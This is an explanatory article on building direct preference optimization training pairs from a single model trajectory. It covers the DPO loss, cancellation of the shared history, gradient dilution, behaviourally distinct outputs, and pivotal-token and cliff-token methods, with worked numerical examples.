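# Preference pairs built from one trajectory: when the chosen and rejected outputs differ clearly enough to train on

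## Preference pairs and the loss that learns from them

A preference pair used to train a language model consists of two outputs for the same context and a label marking one as chosen and the other as rejected. Training on many such pairs shifts the model towards outputs like the chosen ones. Developers usually do this after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good examples, partly because comparisons are easy to collect. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not easily write a good one themselves.

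Both outputs in a preference pair can come from a single run of a model, with the same beginning and different continuations. The training signal then has to come from the difference between the continuations. How clear that difference is matters in practice, because the usual loss for preference pairs will train on any difference, including one the developer didn't intend.

For example, an agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser) might have to fill in a form with the priority set to High. It opens the page, works down the fields and reaches the priority menu, where it selects either High or Low. Selecting High is the chosen output, and selecting Low is the rejected one. The priority field comes from a post-training handbook, *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), which describes a web agent with a program that checks every step and returns PASS or FAIL. Selecting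 Low instead of High returns FAIL.

### Trajectories, judges and on-policy outputs

A trajectory is the full record of one run: the prompt, the model's outputs and actions, and what the environment returned. For the form, the environment returns the state of the page after each click. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on household robots that break safety rules while doing chores, represents a trajectory as a sequence of steps $(h_t, y_t)$. The context $h_t$ contains the instruction, the current observation and the history of earlier outputs, and $y_t$ is the output that the model samples in that context. The choice of priority is one such step, and its $h_t$ includes everything the agent did before it.

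The judge decides which output is better. It can be a person, a program like Verma's checker, or another language model. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on learning from human feedback, Lambert notes that most of the popular preference datasets now get their labels from a strong model that rates other models' outputs. A reward model, which has learned to give any output a numerical score, can also serve as the judge. For writing tasks, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring sampled responses with a reward model and building the pairs from the scores.

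Outputs are on-policy when the model being trained generates them ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a model that chooses actions). Preference training does not strictly need on-policy outputs. Verma's pairs come from recorded runs of Anthropic's model Claude, although the student is a much smaller Qwen model. Verma allows training on another model's outputs for preference training but forbids it for on-policy reinforcement learning, whose formulas assume that the student generated the attempts.

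The origin of an output can still matter a good deal. For the chosen outputs in safety training, Index SLM's developers tried both human-written refusals and refusals the model generated under a system prompt instructing it to refuse. The fine-tuned model gave the human wording low probability, and training towards it raised the refusal rate and made the model lose other abilities. Training on the model's own refusals had neither effect.

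### The DPO loss

Most of what follows uses the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss. The older method was to collect preference pairs, train a reward model on them, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward, with a penalty to keep it near its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that one loss computed directly on the pairs can replace both the reward model training and the reinforcement learning.

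Their derivation starts from the objective of the older route,

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for output $y$ in context $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training. The second term is the penalty. It measures how far the new model's distribution over outputs has moved from that of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The best possible solution has a closed form:

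$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big).$$

In words: take the reference model's probability for each output, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

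The remaining ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, on which the probability that a judge prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. $Z(x)$ would be hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible output, but it depends on the context alone. Both outputs of a pair have the same context, so it drops out of the difference. What remains is the DPO loss:

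$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

In the form example, $x$ is the task together with everything up to the priority menu, $y_c$ is the chosen output (set High) and $y_r$ is the rejected one (set Low). $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to output $y$. An output usually has many tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes, and its log-probability is the sum of theirs. Each fraction divides the current model's probability for an output by the reference model's, so its logarithm, the log-ratio, is positive if the output has become more probable and negative if it has become less so. The margin is the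 chosen output's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, which is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen output than that of the rejected one. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference. Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, as did the Index SLM developers.

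At the first step the model and the reference model are normally identical. Every fraction is then 1 and every log-ratio 0, and since $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, the loss is

$$-\ln \tfrac{1}{2} = \ln 2 \approx 0.693.$$

This holds for every pair, even if the model initially strongly prefers the wrong output. An initial loss far from 0.693 is a sign of a fault in the set-up or a reference model that differs from the starting model.

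The direction of training is in the gradient:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,(g_c - g_r)\,\big], \qquad w = \sigma(\hat r_c^{\,-} + \hat r_r), \qquad \hat r_c^{\,-} = -\hat r_c.$$

Here $g_c$ is the gradient of the chosen output's log-probability, the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and $g_r$ is the same gradient for the rejected output. The implicit rewards $\hat r_c$ and $\hat r_r$ are $\beta$ times the outputs' log-ratios, and $w$ depends on how far the rejected output's implicit reward exceeds the chosen one's. Each update pushes the chosen output's probability up and the rejected one's down, with a larger weight $w$ when the model still ranks the pair wrongly. The weight is 0.88 if the implicit reward of Low exceeds that of High by 2, and 0.12 if High leads by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight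 could cause the model to degenerate.

"Wrongly" has a narrow meaning here because the implicit reward measures change since the reference model. At the first step nothing has changed, so every pair gets a weight of exactly one half, whether the agent sets Low nine times in ten or almost never. The weight also doesn't depend on how strongly the judge preferred one output. As Lambert points out, plain DPO counts all pairs equally, so a pair the judge could barely decide on enters the loss in the same way as one with a blatant mistake.

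### Only the margin enters

The loss takes four lines of code, which Lambert shows in full in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training. The code uses four numbers for each pair: the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs under the model being trained, and the same two under the reference model. For each model, it subtracts the rejected output's log-probability from the chosen output's. It then subtracts the reference model's difference from the trained model's and passes the result through the sigmoid. Because of the subtractions, the loss does not depend on how probable either output is on its own.

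Suppose that the reference model sets High with probability 0.2 and Low with probability 0.6, and does something else (leaves the menu alone, say) the rest of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, two quite different results of training get the same loss:

| | High | Low | Something else | Log-ratio, High | Log-ratio, Low | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
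| Result A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.69 | −0.41 | 1.10 | 0.640 |
| Result B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.69 | −1.79 | 1.10 | 0.640 |

The agent sets the right priority twice as often as before in result A, but half as often in result B, where it mostly does something that neither output in the pair showed. A falling loss is therefore no evidence that the chosen output has become more probable. In real training runs, the chosen output sometimes becomes less probable, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

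There is also a formula for where DPO would end up if the optimization were perfect. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that the model which minimizes the loss satisfies

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi_w$ is the distribution from which the chosen outputs come and $\pi_l$ the distribution of the rejected ones. If the two are the same, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the best model is the reference model: there is nothing to learn. The exponent is the more surprising part. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is 10, so an output that is only a tenth more common among the chosen than among the rejected has its weight multiplied by about 2.6 before normalization. Small but consistent differences can count for a lot, and nothing in the formula separates the differences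 the judge cared about from those that merely came along. The proof assumes that chosen and rejected outputs are drawn independently. A correction of a particular mistake is not independent of that mistake, so for such pairs the formula is better read as a guide than as a prediction.

### Independent answers and same-trajectory pairs

The standard recipe of Rafailov and colleagues samples two answers to each prompt independently and has people label them. Applied to the form, that would mean two complete runs through it. One ends with High and the other with Low, but they probably also differ in the order of the fields, the wording of the free-text boxes and how often the agent went back to check something.

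In a same-trajectory pair, both outputs continue the same history, which comes from one trajectory. The history's own probability cancels out of the loss. *Playpen* (2025), which trains models on dialogue games, has data of both designs. About 10,000 of its pairs compare a successful dialogue with an unsuccessful one from the same starting position. Another 86,000 or so compare two replies that follow an identical conversation up to a branching point. There are probably more of these because one dialogue has many turns at which it could have gone differently.

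Same-trajectory pairs come in three kinds. A branch pair, Lee and colleagues' term, compares two alternative next steps at the same decision. For example, the page and the fields already filled in are the same, but one step writes High and the other writes Low. A correction pair compares a mistake with its correction. The agent writes Low, something shows it the error, and it rewrites the step with High. The rewritten step becomes the chosen output. These two kinds can overlap, because Lee and colleagues get the safe half of their branch pairs by giving the model a critic's feedback on its unsafe action.

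To produce an opposite-instruction pair, one model continues the same history twice under opposed hidden instructions, such as "match the requested priority exactly" and "ignore the requested priority". The developer then removes the instructions and trains on the two continuations. The self-generated refusals in the *Index SLM Technical Report* are similar, but only the chosen output is generated under an instruction. *G-Zero* (2026) also uses a similar method, in which one model answers the same question with and without a hint, and the training aims to teach the model to do without the hint. "Correction pair" and "opposite-instruction pair" are descriptions rather than established terms.

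Such pairs are worth building mainly because one run supplies both the context and a mistake that the model really makes, which are harder to get otherwise. Once an agent has acted, the environment changes, and a second run seldom reaches the same state and then diverges from the first at the right step. Verma works around this by grouping recorded steps by page address, page content and goal, and pairing a PASS with a FAIL from a different attempt that reached the same page. These pairs closely resemble branch pairs, though the two attempts may have reached the page by different paths.

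*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) lines up a failed and a successful run of the same task. If the two runs have no matching state, the method looks for a shared beginning by comparing the sender and first 50 characters of each message, which is only a rough check. It must discard failures on tasks with no successful run, though these are presumably among the tasks where the agent most needs training. The procedure yielded 161 pairs.

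Lee and colleagues instead return the simulator to the step where a single run went wrong and generate an alternative there. This produced about 5.2 times as many usable pairs as ordinary sampling in the same computing time. The rejected output is also on-policy by construction, which matters because lowering the probability of an output the model would hardly ever produce changes its behavior little. But sampling again at the same point is likely to repeat the mistake, so the chosen output needs outside help, such as a critic's feedback or an instruction, and that help can leave traces in the text.

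## What a shared history cancels from the training signal

Because a text's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, it can be split at any point. For a same-trajectory pair, the useful place is where the two outputs part. Let $h$ be the shared history, and let $y_c$ and $y_r$ be the chosen and rejected continuations. For any model $\pi$,

$$\log \pi(h, y_c) = \log \pi(h) + \log \pi(y_c \mid h), \qquad \log \pi(h, y_r) = \log \pi(h) + \log \pi(y_r \mid h).$$

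The margin $M$ is therefore

$$M = \Big[\log \tfrac{\pi_\theta(h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(h)} + \log \tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid h)}\Big] - \Big[\log \tfrac{\pi_\theta(h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(h)} + \log \tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid h)}\Big].$$

The history term is the same in both brackets, so it cancels for both the trained model and the reference model. Its gradients cancel too, and both results hold throughout training. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result token by token. Before the first position where the outputs differ, identical tokens follow identical prefixes, so their contributions cancel and the update comes only from the tokens at and after that position.

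### The priority field in numbers

Suppose the reference model gives High a probability of 0.30 and Low 0.60 at the priority menu, and training swaps the two. Suppose training also raises the log-probability of the history from −240 to −236.

| | History | High, given history | Low, given history | History + High | History + Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −240 | −1.204 | −0.511 | −241.204 | −240.511 |
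| Trained model | −236 | −0.511 | −1.204 | −236.511 | −237.204 |
| Log-ratio | 4 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 4.693 | 3.307 |

The margin is 4.693 − 3.307 = 1.386, and the two middle columns give the same value without the history. With $\beta = 0.1$, the sigmoid's input is 0.139, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. This drop is small even though the agent has gone from being twice as likely to choose Low to being twice as likely to choose High.

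A model computes a raw score for every possible next token, exponentiates the scores, and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. If High and Low are single tokens, they share this total because they share a context. The total therefore also cancels, and the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their raw scores. The loss pushes High's score up and Low's down, and puts no direct pressure on other tokens' scores. Raising High's score by 0.693 and lowering Low's by the same amount gives exactly the swap in the table.

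The history's probability can still change, as it does in the table, because all tokens share the model's parameters. According to the formula in *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026), a small training step changes any token's log-probability in proportion to the inner product of that token's gradient and the gradient of the pair's margin. Tokens in the history add nothing to the margin's gradient, but this inner product can be nonzero for them, so they can become more or less probable.

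Fodeh and colleagues point out that the cancellation also has a drawback, because DPO does not directly correct the model when it is unsure of a correct token in the shared part. An agent that reaches the priority menu in only one run out of five learns from the pair what to do at the menu, but not how to get there more often.

Some variants of DPO average the log-probability over an output's tokens instead of summing it. If the code counts the shared history as part of each output, the history then cancels only when the two outputs are equally long. With a history of 1,000 tokens, a chosen continuation of 10 and a rejected one of 30, the history keeps a total weight of 1000/1010 − 1000/1030, or about 0.019, compared with about 0.010 for the ten chosen tokens together. Putting the history in the prompt, outside the average, avoids the problem.

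### Two whole runs and the credit-assignment problem

A developer could instead pair two complete runs through the form, each 20 steps long. One succeeds, and the other fails because the agent chose Low at step 14. The environment's responses still drop out. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, write the probability of a run as a product of the model's action probabilities and separate factors for the tools and the checker. Those separate factors are the same for the trained model and the reference model, so they vanish from the ratio. The model's own actions remain:

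$$M = \sum_{t=1}^{20} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^{c}\mid h_t^{c})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^{c}\mid h_t^{c})} \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{20} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^{r}\mid h_t^{r})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^{r}\mid h_t^{r})}.$$

Here $a_t^c$ and $a_t^r$ are the actions at step $t$ of the successful and the failed run, and $h_t^c$ and $h_t^r$ are the histories before them. The loss pushes down the probability of all 20 actions in the failed run, including the 19 good ones. A label on a whole run doesn't solve the credit-assignment problem, which is to work out which steps deserve credit or blame for the outcome. Truong and colleagues point out that every action gets the same supervision regardless of what it contributed. Verma advises against pairing whole runs because a failed run is usually mostly correct.

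The opposite error occurs in the successful run, where training reinforces a pointless detour along with every other step. *InT* (2026), which deals with long chains of reasoning, describes both errors and warns that over hundreds of steps the noise can overwhelm the signal.

A model can still learn from whole-run pairs. Successful and failed runs can both include filling in the title field correctly, so over many pairs the pushes on that step partly offset each other, while the pushes on Low mostly point the same way. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) also cites theoretical work showing that DPO implicitly learns a value for each token from labels on whole outputs, but it adds that this information is hard to extract. Averaging over whole-run pairs takes many examples, whereas one same-trajectory pair isolates step 14.

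Step-DPO, a method for mathematical reasoning, pairs a correct and an incorrect continuation of the same correct beginning, so it does not penalize the shared steps. But as Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) point out in *GAW-PO*, a person or a strong model must locate the first error. The developer must then sample new continuations from that point.

### What remains after the split

Suppose one output sets the priority field to High and the other sets it to Low, and both then tick the same box and click Submit. The words for these later steps are the same, but the model predicts them from different contexts. Their log-probabilities and gradients can therefore differ, so they need not cancel.

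*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives every prefix a baseline value, which reflects how well the output is likely to turn out from that point, regardless of which token comes next. The baseline cancels when two tokens follow the same prefix, but when the prefixes differ, a simple comparison credits the next token with a difference that earlier tokens caused. The paper corrects for this with a weight that shrinks the credit when the chosen output's prefix was already the better one. At the point where a same-trajectory pair splits, the prefixes are identical, so the weight is exactly 1.

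The longer the continuations, the more a same-trajectory pair resembles a pair of whole runs. A theorem from Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, gives some idea of how fast this happens. It puts an upper bound on the probability that the chosen output's average reward per token is no higher than the rejected one's. Suppose both continuations have $n$ tokens, each token's reward can vary over a range $c$, and only one token differs in expected reward, by $d$. Their bound then becomes

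$$P(\text{chosen average} \le \text{rejected average}) \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{n\,c^2}\right).$$

With $d = c$, the bound is 0.37 for a single token and 0.99 for 100 tokens, because variation in the other 99 tokens can outweigh the difference at one decisive token. A bound of 0.99 is too loose to guarantee anything useful, though the ranking may still usually be correct.

A shared history also doesn't cancel differences in style after the split. If the chosen continuation opens with "Let me check the request again" and the rejected one goes straight to the menu, the loss raises the probability of that sentence along with that of High. The risk is greater when a critic's feedback or a special instruction helped produce the chosen continuation.

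### Gradient dilution

Fodeh and colleagues use the term gradient dilution for what happens when most of the tokens after the split are routine. They divide the remaining gradient into two parts,

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \;\propto\; G_{\mathrm{crit}} + G_{\mathrm{non}},$$

where $G_{\mathrm{crit}}$ comes from the tokens that decide whether the output is correct and $G_{\mathrm{non}}$ from all the others. If the other tokens far outnumber the critical ones, much of the update can go to text that has no bearing on the label.

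The models read a text and write structured records in JSON, a format full of braces, quotation marks and repeated field names. In one task, PV-Miner, the model marks passages in messages between patients and healthcare providers and gives each passage a code and a more specific sub-code. In the other, SciERC, the model identifies the entities in scientific texts, the relations between them and the mentions that refer to the same thing. Critical tokens make up about 20.0% of the correct outputs in PV-Miner and 13.4% in SciERC.

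The chosen output is the correct set of records, and the rejected one is a slightly altered, incorrect copy in the same valid format. In one example, a provider writes "No worries! Thank you for letting me know." The rejected output changes the code for the first phrase from PartnershipProvider to PartnershipPatient, and the sub-code for the second from Appreciation/Gratitude to signoff. The quoted passages and the other labels stay the same. The developers took 40% of the pairs from ambiguities that experts had noted during annotation and generated the other 60% from the model's typical confusions. These pairs also share everything up to the first error, although they aren't strictly same-trajectory pairs, because neither output is a continuation sampled from a run.

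Fodeh and colleagues' method, TAB-PO, keeps the DPO loss and adds a term that raises the probability of any token in the chosen output whose probability is below 0.87. The term is also meant to stop correct tokens from losing probability during training. They trained six Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, each already fine-tuned on the task. The table shows the average change in F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall, relative to the fine-tuned models. The DPO column averages their results for the individual models.

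| | Plain DPO | TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|
| PV-Miner, code | −0.6 | +4.5 |
| PV-Miner, sub-code | +0.4 | +6.2 |
| SciERC, relations | +0.6 | +7.9 |
| SciERC, coreference | +1.5 | +10.1 |

Plain DPO gains very little from these pairs, and on PV-Miner codes it made four of the six models worse. Measurements during training are also consistent with the dilution explanation. A visible share of plain DPO's updates went to JSON formatting, while TAB-PO shifted the updates towards the critical tokens.

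It is less clear that dilution explains most of the gap. The added term is essentially more supervised training on correct answers, and it also reaches uncertain tokens before the split, where DPO has no direct effect. A more direct remedy for dilution is to give critical tokens a larger weight in the loss. Fodeh and colleagues added this weighting to TAB-PO with a 3-billion-parameter model, which raised the sub-code score from 78.1 to 79.6 and the relation score from 46.7 to 47.1. These gains are small, though TAB-PO may already have fixed most of the problem. It is harder to explain why the code score fell to 61.6 when they lowered the threshold from 0.87 to 0.25, so that the added term acted on fewer tokens. Plain DPO, which has no such term, scored 74.8 with the same model.

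Counting tokens also exaggerates the dilution, because routine tokens are mostly easy to predict. Dutulescu and colleagues note that the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's raw scores has a total size of $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. That is 1.4 for High at 0.30 and 0.02 for a closing brace at 0.99, so it would take 70 such braces, with gradients all in the same direction, to match High. Dilution should therefore be worst when the text after the split is long and hard to predict, as free prose is.

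Some evidence comes from ordinary dialogue, where the two answers were not built to share a beginning. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that 69 token types, mostly function words, punctuation and formatting, made up 55.1% of all response tokens in a widely used preference dataset. They then had a reward model compare the two answers in each pair. It agreed with the human labels 67.8% of the time on the full answers, 61.4% without the frequent tokens, and 51.7%, barely better than chance, with only the frequent tokens. Leaving the frequent tokens out of the DPO loss raised one model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, from 49.7% to 52.8%. Dutulescu and colleagues reduced the penalty on rejected tokens that seemed useful for the chosen answer, and gained about one point over DPO on average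 across 11 benchmarks.

For pairs cut from a trajectory, a simpler way to limit dilution is to end both outputs as soon as the decision is complete. The loss then covers little more than the choice between High and Low, and the judge can still read the rest of the run before choosing the label.

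## What makes two outputs behaviourally distinct

Ending both outputs at the decision helps only if the decisions differ. If one output contains "High" and the other "high", and the form accepts both, the pair differs only in capitalisation, and nobody wants the model to learn that difference.

Two outputs are behaviourally distinct if a judge who has the shared history and a rule stated in advance can reliably tell which one shows the wanted behaviour, because the two do different things. "Behaviourally distinct" is a description, not an established technical term. The judge needs the history because High is only right if the user asked for it. The rule must be stated in advance because any two texts differ somehow, and a judge looking for the better one will usually find a reason to pick one. "Reliably" means that the verdict stays the same when the judge repeats the comparison, when the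 outputs swap places and when another competent judge makes the comparison. The requirement that the outputs do different things excludes pairs that the judge gets right for an irrelevant reason, such as the chosen output being longer.

### Four test cases

| Pair | Rule | Difference in wording | Difference in behaviour | Distinct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High / Low | Set the priority the user requested | One word | The form has the right or the wrong priority | Yes |
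| "I cannot open the page" / "I can't open the page" | Report failures to the user | One word | None | No |
| Two differently worded refusals to explain how to break into a house | Do not give the instructions | Almost every word | None | No |
| A refusal and an answer with the instructions | Do not give the instructions | Almost every word | One output gives the instructions | Yes |

Whether two outputs are behaviourally distinct depends on the rule, not on how much their wording differs. A one-word difference can be decisive in one pair and irrelevant in another, and so can a complete rewrite. Under a style rule that forbids contractions, "cannot" and "can't" are behaviourally distinct. The two refusals would also be distinct if the rule required a refusal to suggest a locksmith and only one of them did.

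Differences in wording still affect training. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on pairs whose chosen answers all came from a stronger model, Gemma-2-9B, and whose rejected answers all came from a weaker one, Mistral-7B. The trained model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 10.4% to 9.0%, although its length-corrected win rate rose slightly, from 12.6% to 13.3%. Of the ten tokens whose frequency increased most in its answers, five were emoji tokens and most of the others were formatting, such as asterisks for bold text. The same kinds of token were more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. The model had learned a consistent difference between the two sources rather than the difference that made Gemma's answers better.

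Behavioural distinctness is also separate from the quality gap. A reward model might score a warm refusal well above a curt one, although both withhold the requested instructions. It may also give almost the same score to asking a clarifying question and answering straight away, which are plainly different behaviours. A developer who wants the agent to ask more questions can still use that second pair, because the rule for choosing between the outputs is clear.

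### Change in the chance of success

A checker can test the priority field directly. In a long mathematical solution it is harder to say which choice mattered, because the checker only sees the final answer. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, dealt with this by measuring how much each token changes the probability of ending up with a correct answer. They built Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, and called the method Pivotal Token Search. It works as follows:

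1. Take a question with a known answer and a complete solution. To estimate the chance of success after any prefix of the solution, let the model continue from that prefix many times and count how often the final answer is correct.
2. Compare the estimates before and after a segment of the solution, beginning with the whole text. If they differ by less than a threshold, $p_{\mathrm{gap}}$, drop the segment.
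3. Otherwise split the segment in two and repeat the comparison on each part, until the remaining segments are single tokens. Keep the tokens with a sharp change.
4. Use the question and everything before such a token as the context. The chosen output is one token that raises the chance of success, and the rejected output is one token that lowers it.

The result is the shortest possible kind of branch pair. The search also takes fairly little compute. If a 300-token solution contains one pivotal token, repeatedly halving the text finds it with about nine new estimates instead of 300. Both tokens in the pair come from continuations the search has already sampled.

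In one example, GPT-4o starts a competition problem with a 0.31 chance of success. Sampling the word "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, raises that chance sharply, and sampling "(a" a little later lowers it again. Abdin and colleagues mark both as pivotal because each changes the chance of success by at least 0.2. If the whole solution were the chosen output, DPO would also reinforce "(a", and would do so strongly because its probability was only 0.12.

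The developers searched only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy or very hard questions. This gave about 247,000 pairs, more than half of them from multiple-choice questions and most of the rest from mathematics. They added 3,000 pairs on safety and on questions the model couldn't answer. A second round of DPO used about 850,000 full-length pairs that GPT-4o had labelled. The table shows Abdin and colleagues' scores for each combination.

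| | Before DPO | One-token pairs | Full-length pairs | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| ArenaHard (chat, with a GPT-4 judge) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

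One-token pairs account for nearly all of the gain on MATH and did not cause the large loss on DROP. But the two rounds also differ in their questions, the models that wrote the answers, the labels and the number of pairs. Isolating the effect of the one-token format would require training on full-length pairs from the same questions with the same checker.

A pivotal token isn't always a behavioural difference in the sense defined above. Abdin and colleagues note that pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In one of their examples, multiplying both sides of an equation by each denominator in turn is just as valid as cross-multiplying, but Phi-4 succeeds more often when it cross-multiplies. A judge with the rule "take a valid step" could not separate the two, and only sampling can show which step leads this model to succeed more often. So the method measures how much a choice affects one model's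 chance of success, which is useful for training that model and less useful for deciding what another model should learn.

Two outputs can also be clearly distinct but lead to nearly the same chance of success. Suppose the agent always rereads the form before submitting it and corrects wrong fields. Choosing Low then barely lowers its chance of success, although High and Low are as distinct as before. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such recoveries in *Cliff Tokens*, using seven models of up to 8 billion parameters. They call a token a cliff token if the chance of success drops significantly when the model produces it. Of the 358 solutions with at least one cliff token, 32.4% still reached the correct answer. In one of these, the chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34, later from 0.44 to 0.16, and then recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait". Neither drop occurred at the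 arithmetic error.

Recoveries can also make the search miss pivotal tokens. If a drop and a recovery fall within the same segment, the estimates at its two ends are similar, and the search discards the segment without looking inside. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that their search is only sure to find every pivotal token if the chance of success moves in nearly one direction throughout. Ko and colleagues estimated the chance of success after every token, then tested how many cliff tokens they would find by comparing only the ends of fixed chunks. They found 40.7% with chunks of 4 tokens and 34.5% with chunks of 32. Pivotal Token Search starts from the whole solution, so it probably misses many too, although the chunk test doesn't measure this directly because it has no recursive splitting.

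Then there is sampling noise. Ko and colleagues used 64 continuations per position, and with so few, an apparent drop of 0.2 may be chance. They therefore count a drop from $\hat p_{t-1}$ to $\hat p_t$ only if

$$\hat p_{t-1}-\hat p_t \;>\; 0.1 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})+\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{64}}.$$

A drop from 0.5 to 0.3 does not count, because it is smaller than the right-hand side, 0.24. A drop from 0.2 to 0 counts, because the right-hand side is then 0.18. A fixed threshold would treat both drops the same way. If the true chance stayed at 0.5 for the whole text, even this stricter rule would flag roughly 3 tokens in every 1,000, so false flags can add up in a long solution. But most cliff tokens seem to be real. When Ko and colleagues sampled fresh continuations of incorrect solutions, Llama-3.1-8B solved grade-school problems 60% of the time from just before the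 first cliff token and 23% of the time from just after it.

Such precision takes a lot of compute. Estimating every position of a 300-token solution with 64 continuations per position takes about 2.9 million generated tokens, and the whole study of 1,610 solutions used 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors. The method also needs a checker that can score thousands of continuations automatically, which limits it to mathematics, code, multiple-choice questions and tasks like Verma's form. For agents, the environment must also be easy to reset.

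A model may also learn little from a pair even when the chance of success changes a lot. Ko and colleagues trained three models on one-token pairs with a cliff token as the rejected output, and sorted the pairs by the probability the model had given that token before training. When that probability was above about 0.99, training changed it by at most 0.06 percentage points on average. For cliff tokens that the model had been less sure of, the probability fell by up to 5 points, and accuracy improved more. This is partly because the same margin changes a probability less when it starts close to 1. In the earlier example, a margin of 1.386 took Low from 0.60 to 0.30. If Low starts at 0.995 and High at 0.005, the same margin only takes Low to 0.98.

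### Density of the wanted difference

The emoji result led Huang and Goyal to ask how much of the total difference between two outputs is difference that the developer wants. They call their measure the distance-calibrated reward margin, or DCRM:

$$\mathrm{DCRM}(y_c,y_r)=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+\epsilon}.$$

The "reward margin" $r_\Delta$ is the quality gap according to a reward model, not the margin in the DPO loss. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one output into the other. The third quantity, $p_\Delta$, is the absolute difference between the outputs' log-probabilities under the reference model. Setting $\epsilon = 1$ prevents division by zero. The sigmoid maps the quality gap to a range from −0.5 to 0.5, so a pair with the wrong output marked as chosen gets a negative score.

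The outputs High and Low, with probabilities 0.30 and 0.60, have an edit distance of 1 and log-probabilities that differ by 0.7, so their total distance is 1.7. With a quality gap of 2, the numerator is 0.881 − 0.5 = 0.381, and the DCRM is 0.381/(1.7 + 1) = 0.141. A refusal and a compliant answer with the same quality gap but a total distance of 240 have a DCRM of 0.381/(240 + 1) = 0.0016.

Huang and Goyal built many preference datasets from the same 60,000 prompts, trained three small models on them, and compared each dataset's average DCRM with the improvement after training. The correlation was 0.59 for AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate, 0.49 for Arena-Hard and 0.20 for MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversations. On AlpacaEval, the individual parts of the formula correlated somewhat less strongly with improvement, at −0.51 for edit distance, −0.55 for the log-probability difference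 and 0.43 for the quality gap. Beyond a certain average DCRM, further increases brought no clear benefit, perhaps because the reward model is imperfect.

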